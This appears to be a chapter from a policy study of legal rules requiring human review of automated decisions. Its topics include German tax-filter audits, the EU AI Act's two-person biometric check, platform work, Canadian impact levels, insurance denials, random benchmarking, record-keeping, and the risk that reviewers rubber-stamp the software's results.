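In Germany, a computer filter checks income tax returns for risks, and if it finds none, the tax office can issue the assessment without an official reading the return. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code allows this on four conditions. The system must select a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to examine comprehensively. Officials must also check the cases the filter flags and be able to select others themselves, and the authorities must regularly test whether the system achieves its purpose.

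In 2016 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, warned parliament that a systematic distortion in the filter could affect taxpayers across a whole state or tax year, which is a good reason for such safeguards.

The Code does not specify how many cases are sufficient. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the state audit office, reports in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) that Rhineland-Palatinate cut the share of cases it drew from 3 to 2 per cent, the rate in the other states, starting with the 2018 tax year. Its tax offices make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2 per cent would be about 26,000.

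The auditors reread 488 randomly selected assessments that officials were supposed to have examined comprehensively, and found defects in 293 (60 per cent). Officials had made further enquiries in only one case in five. They had skipped simple checks, such as the distance between a taxpayer's home and workplace, even when the claim looked doubtful. The auditors saw no difference in scope or depth between these examinations and the ordinary handling of flagged returns.

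The 60 per cent is the share of human examinations that the auditors found defective. It is not the error rate of the automated assessments, because the auditors also counted a failure to investigate as a defect, whether or not the return was wrong. In the cases where they could quantify the mistakes, officials had set tax about €184,000 too low and about €9,000 too high. Almost all the money was in the taxpayers' favour, so complaints would hardly have revealed it.

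Careless examination also makes the filter look more accurate than it is. The federal and state working groups that adjust the filter rely largely on the randomly selected cases. If an official approves a faulty return, the records show no correction, and the filter appears to have been correct in not flagging it. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had the same problem, as described in section 5. Its random sample was sound, but reviewers passed too many of the files.

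The auditors wanted written rules requiring officials to request receipts, consider even small amounts, and stop accepting claims merely because they are plausible. They also wanted section heads to sign off on the randomly selected cases. The state tax office answered that most of the cases predated its training courses and that officials had since begun to correct more returns. It rejected the sign-off proposal because the federal government and the states were working on a different system of signatures. Meanwhile, the number of staff assigned to the risk system had fallen.

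Auditors in Berlin and Bavaria had reached similar findings. ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) describes how the Bavarian finance ministry declined in 2022 to set up quality assurance teams because the states had no evidence that such teams improved the work. The audit office replied that only North Rhine-Westphalia had such teams, so one could hardly expect evidence from across the states. After parliament asked again, the ministry reported that it had discussed the subject at a conference and in training. The audit office then declared its concerns largely met, although neither side gave figures showing whether the examinations had improved.

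A smaller sample might work better. If 5 per cent of assessments were wrong and officials made no mistakes in checking them, 2,600 files would be enough to estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. Rhineland-Palatinate could then spend ten times as long on each file for the same money. The tax office also uses the draw to discourage false claims, and that deterrent would weaken somewhat because a taxpayer's chance of selection would drop from one in 50 to one in 500.

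### Two people for a biometric match

The EU's AI Act requires review based on the type of system. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people with the necessary training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

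A second reviewer helps mainly when the two work "separately". If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9 per cent. If the second reviewer knows the first one's answer and always follows it, the figure remains 30 per cent. Even separate review does not help when both reviewers look at the same blurred picture of two similar faces. Requiring two confirmations also loses some true matches. If each reviewer independently and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of these, nearly 10 per cent will fail to get both confirmations.

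EU or national law may waive the second check as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, even though their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The rule also covers only the matches that the software reports.

### Dismissals and closed accounts

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers, including the self-employed. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Other automated decisions that affect a worker's conditions don't require a human decision-maker, though the worker can ask for a review of important ones.

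The directive also requires each platform to evaluate, at least every two years and with the workers' representatives, how its automated systems affect workers. This evaluation resembles an audit, but the platform must act if it finds that individual decisions have infringed workers' rights. Unusually, the directive also requires platforms to provide enough staff to carry out the oversight and to give them the training and authority to override the software. It doesn't specify a number of staff or cases, so national authorities will have to judge what is enough.

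In September 2026 California banned dismissals decided by AI alone. As under Article 22, an employer could avoid the ban by adding a manager who approves whatever the software recommends. To use the ban, a dismissed worker would have to find out how little the manager did, and the employer holds that information.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's directive on automated decisions, introduced in section 1, sets its requirements according to the stakes instead of listing the decisions it covers. A federal department completes a questionnaire about its planned system, and the score places the system in one of four impact levels. An official has to make the decision only at the third and fourth levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

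Stakes are a better guide to when review is needed than the type of technology, but each department scores its own system. A department that wants to avoid the cost of human decisions has a reason to describe the effects as mild. Departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can object to a doubtful score. The assessments don't show how often officials depart from the software's proposals, and outsiders would need the case records to find out.

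### Clinicians and insurance denials

Several American states require a clinician to decide before an insurer refuses care on medical grounds. Under California's law, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or modify care because it isn't medically necessary. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and to use independent medical judgment. Both laws allow software to approve requests. By contrast, under the Social Security rule in section 5, federal reviewers check awards but not denials.

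The clinician may add little. Federal rules already required a physician or other suitable professional to review medical-necessity denials in Medicare Advantage in 2019, when the inspectors in section 6 estimated that 13 per cent of the denials were wrong. Some of those denials were based on missing documents rather than medical judgment, but others had gone to a clinician. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor could not have opened a patient's file in that time, but her name would still appear on the refusal. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of its process.

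### A court acting on its own motion

In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the EU Court of Justice considered the payment order procedure, a quick way for a creditor to obtain an enforceable order if the debtor does not object. A Spanish bank sought an order against a borrower whose loan contract charged 29 per cent interest on late payments. The borrower had not objected, but the local court declared the interest term void on its own initiative and reduced the rate to 19 per cent.

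The Court of Justice held that national law may not stop a court from examining such a term on its own motion when the court already has the facts and law it needs. It reasoned that consumers might not object because the deadline was short, a defence would cost too much relative to the debt, or they didn't know their rights. Section 1 gives largely the same reasons for treating silence as weak evidence that a decision is right. The Court also held that a judge must strike out an unfair term rather than rewrite it, because a bank that risked only having its rate lowered would have little reason to leave such terms out.

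In *Finanmadrid* (2016) the Court considered payment orders issued by a court official who had no power to examine the contract's terms. It held that the judge who later enforces such an order must be able to examine them. Neither case concerned an automated decision, but *Finanmadrid* would matter if a court let software issue payment orders, because someone would still have to be able to examine the contract before the debtor's wages were taken.

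This duty covers only the errors that the creditor's own documents reveal. A judge can find an unfair clause by reading the contract, but the contract won't show that the debtor has already paid. The duty also works only if judges have time to read the documents. The Los Angeles court staff in section 7 had about four minutes for each uncontested debt case.

The table compares the rules on the points that decide whether a review duty can work.

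| Rule | Who reviews | How many cases | Must anyone publish reversal rates? | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone at the organisation | Those in which a person asks | No | The organisation pays |
| German Fiscal Code, section 88(5) | Tax officials | A "sufficient" random sample, 2% in practice, plus flagged cases | No | Ordinary tax office staff |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people at the organisation using the system | Every match it acts on, with exceptions | No | The organisation pays |
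| Platform Work Directive | The platform's staff | Every restriction, suspension or termination | No, but workers' representatives receive the evaluations | The platform must provide enough staff |
| Canada's directive | A federal official | Every decision at the two highest levels | No | The department's own budget |
| State insurance laws | A clinician, usually paid by the insurer | Every denial on medical grounds | No | The insurer pays |
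| *Banco Español de Crédito* | A judge | Payment orders where the court has the necessary facts | No | Ordinary court staff |

The public in Germany knows how the reviews went only because state auditors reread the files. The Fiscal Code forbids publishing details of the risk system if that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. This is a fair reason to keep the system's rules secret, but a tax cheat would learn very little from the share of randomly selected returns that officials corrected.

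### Prospective benchmarking

*Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2019), by the Stanford law professors David Engstrom and Daniel Ho, proposes a random draw that also shows how an AI tool changes the decisions of the people using it. Engstrom and Ho call this prospective benchmarking. Before an agency begins to use a tool, it reserves a random share of its future cases. Officials decide the reserved cases without the tool and use it for the rest. The agency then compares the two groups. Because the cases were divided at random, it can attribute a large difference to the tool, as in the veterans' experiment in section 5.

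A hypothetical agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year and reserves 2,000 for officials to decide without its automated tool. These officials award benefits in 56 per cent of their cases, compared with 50 per cent for officials who use the tool. The margin of error on the difference is about two points, so the tool has almost certainly made awards less common.

The agency can learn more by running the tool on the reserved cases and hiding its answers from officials. Suppose the tool recommends refusal in 40 per cent of all cases, and officials refuse 90 per cent of those claims when they see the recommendation but 75 per cent when they don't. The 15-point gap measures how far the tool sways officials who are supposed to use their own judgment. Because the gap applies to 40 per cent of cases, it accounts for the whole six-point fall in awards.

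Benchmarking, as Engstrom and Ho describe it, measures a tool's effect but doesn't show which group decided correctly, since unaided officials also make many mistakes. To find that out, the agency would need experts to decide a sample of files from both groups without knowing which group each file came from. Benchmarking also doesn't include a review of the individual claims the tool handled. If it uncovered a fault, the agency would still have to correct the affected decisions in bulk, as described in section 8.

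The random draw separates it from ordinary evaluation. Engstrom and Ho describe how the Social Security Administration compared branches that had chosen a new way of grouping similar cases with branches that had refused it. The branches that chose it might have done better simply because their managers were more energetic. Engstrom and Ho also found no serious attempt by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, to compare its software's flags on investment advisers' disclosures with an investigator's own reading, particularly where the software had flagged nothing.

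They also say that the reserved cases supply fresh data when claimants or conditions change, give a government a performance standard for a contractor whose software it cannot inspect, and keep officials in practice. The only drawback, in their view, is that some decisions are made without the tool's help. That seems too optimistic, because the agency has to keep people who can do the job unaided, and claimants in the reserved group may wait longer only because they were randomly assigned to it.

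Congress or a president could require agencies to benchmark their automated tools. Congress could also tell courts to defer more readily to agencies that do, and courts could treat adopting a tool without benchmarking evidence as arbitrary. Engstrom and Ho doubt that agencies will volunteer, because an agency gains more from announcing a success than from discovering a failure. They cite Sunnyvale, California, which politicians in the 1990s held up as a model of performance measurement. When its performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and it later dropped the overall index.

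They considered an oversight board of officials, academics and affected groups as an alternative to benchmarking, but thought it would take up scarce staff time and lack information about how the tools worked in daily use. Benchmarking would supply some of that information, so an agency could sensibly have both.

*The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a later essay that Ho co-wrote, proposes something closer to a random audit. It recommends placing a human "alongside the loop", meaning that agencies would regularly have people check a random sample of the AI's outputs for correctness and fairness. The essay does not specify a sample size or say who would pay. Compared with benchmarking, this approach has the advantage that people check real outputs and can correct them, but the drawback that they see the machine's answer before forming their own.

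### Records without which nobody can review

A reviewer can examine only the records that someone has kept. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call a system reviewable if its records let an outsider assess both single decisions and the process that produced them. They take the idea from judicial review in English administrative law, where a court can ask whether an official relied on irrelevant facts without knowing what she was thinking. Similarly, a reviewer can often find a fault in an automated decision from its input data, without an explanation of the model.

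The framework divides the life of a system into four stages.

| Stage | Records to keep | A question they would help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, impact assessment, contract with the supplier | Does the agency have a right to inspect the supplier's system? |
| Building the model | Choice of data, training and test procedures | Did anyone test the system on people like this claimant? |
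| Making decisions | Data entered, output, any human action | Did a person look at the case, and for how long? |
| Investigation | Audits, faults found, changes made | Did the agency reopen similar cases? |

The questions in the last column are illustrations. The one about contracts resembles a real case in Australia, where an applicant could not find out how software had calculated rent subsidies because a supplier owned the system. Kristen Mendyk's computer log, in section 8, is a real example for the question about whether a person looked at the case.

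Cobbe and colleagues warn against keeping every record. Huge files can hide important facts, by accident or on purpose, and a detailed record of each person's dealings with an agency is itself a form of surveillance. They want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will use them. They also say organisations often fail to record human choices, such as the reasons for buying a system, because no one realises that a reviewer will need them.

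The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Khadija Cole, in section 8, said she first heard of her alleged fraud more than a year after the computer had recorded it. An organisation that kept logs for only six months could have deleted hers before she knew of the allegation.

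Reviewability does not specify what should trigger a review or require anyone to start one. The organisation that builds or runs the system bears the cost, and planning for reviewability from the start is much cheaper than adding it later.

### Software as the first reviewer

Recent research points towards having software read every decision first and pass the doubtful ones to people. Barach's ranking of hiring decisions in section 2 and the food benefits simulation in section 7, both from 2026, follow this design, but neither imposes a duty to review. Engstrom and Ho describe an older tool, already in use at the Social Security Administration, that checks human judges' draft decisions for errors.

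The gain could be large. Section 2 imagined an agency with 100,000 decisions, 5,000 of them wrong, and ten reviewers who can handle 18,667 cases. Suppose that an AI reviewer flags 70 per cent of the wrong decisions and 10 per cent of the correct ones. The human reviewers then receive 13,000 cases, 3,500 of them wrong. If they still recognise 60 per cent of the errors in the cases they review, they catch 2,100, compared with 560 in a random draw of 18,667 cases. They also have time to review a random sample of the 87,000 unflagged decisions, which include the other 1,500 errors.

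Review could fail in two ways. First, reviewers may trust the flag too much. If that raised their false reversals from 2 to 20 per cent of the correct decisions they see, they would make 1,900 new errors and cancel most of the gain. Second, the AI reviewer may repeat the first system's mistakes because both use the same record, and an agency could still report that it had reviewed every decision twice. The random sample of unflagged cases can catch these mistakes only if the people who examine it can consult a source outside that record.

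An AI reviewer also would not satisfy most of the rules above. German law requires officials to examine the random sample, the AI Act requires review by two natural persons, and the Platform Work Directive allows only a human being to close an account. Software may help these people choose what to examine.

### Cost and delay

Martin and colleagues argue that blanket duties of human review can harm the people they are meant to protect. They object to rules that apply the same safeguards to everything called AI, because a program that checks whether a form is blank differs greatly from one that refuses a claim. If claimants could opt out of both and many did, an agency would have to run automated and human systems side by side, and everyone would wait longer. Human systems are already slow and often wrong. American states paid unemployment benefits on time in 97 per cent of cases before the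 pandemic and in fewer than 60 per cent once claims surged. Human decisions to refuse food benefits were incorrect or lacked proper notice in nearly half of cases in 2022.

One proposal is that scrutiny should grow with a system's autonomy. This is sensible, although autonomy is an imperfect measure of risk. A tool that only ranks cases can determine who waits a year, and one that only suggests an answer may effectively settle the case if officials seldom disagree with it. The US government has so far used a simpler structure. Its March 2024 memo on federal agencies' use of AI required a set of safeguards for "rights-impacting" systems, and the memo that replaced it in April 2025 does much the same for "high-impact" ones.

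Reviewing a random sample addresses the cost objection well, because the sample need not grow with the number of decisions. But it does little for someone who is about to lose her income through a mistake, since her case will probably not be in the sample. For decisions like hers, a rule can limit delay by holding back only harmful outcomes for review. Under the clinician laws, software can approve a scan at once, and only a refusal has to wait for a doctor. An insurer that approves most requests would then need clinicians for a small share of them, though it would have a reason to make those few doctors work very fast.

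### Rubber-stamping and blame

The German audits are probably the best evidence for the claim that mandatory review turns into a formality. The law required a comprehensive examination, the sample was random, and the reviewers were trained officials, yet most of the examinations were defective. A statute that prescribes only the number of cases makes this more likely, because an agency can meet the number without examining the cases properly.

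Auditors needed only 488 files to expose the problem in a state that makes over a million assessments a year. A law could therefore require an outside body to reread a small random sample of reviewed cases every year and publish how many errors the reviewers missed. Planting errors, as Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests, would partly serve the same purpose at lower cost, as long as someone other than the reviewers' managers chose the errors. Either method would give an agency a reason to allow enough time per case, since rushed reviews would show up in the results.

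Critics such as Green also fear that the reviewer will take the blame for a system that others chose and designed. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens agrees that the reviewer should not bear sole responsibility, and gives the example of Polish employment offices, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff feared punishment for mistakes and rarely departed from the algorithm's result. Fear of blame therefore contributes to rubber-stamping, because agreeing with the algorithm is safe when only disagreement is recorded.

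The Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee automated systems from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions, including when they override a decision. The Dutch draft adds that reviewers should be able to overrule the algorithm without being punished for a mistake, while the organisation still checks the quality of their work. To check it fairly, the organisation would have to examine a random sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the algorithm, at the same rate as those in which they overruled it.
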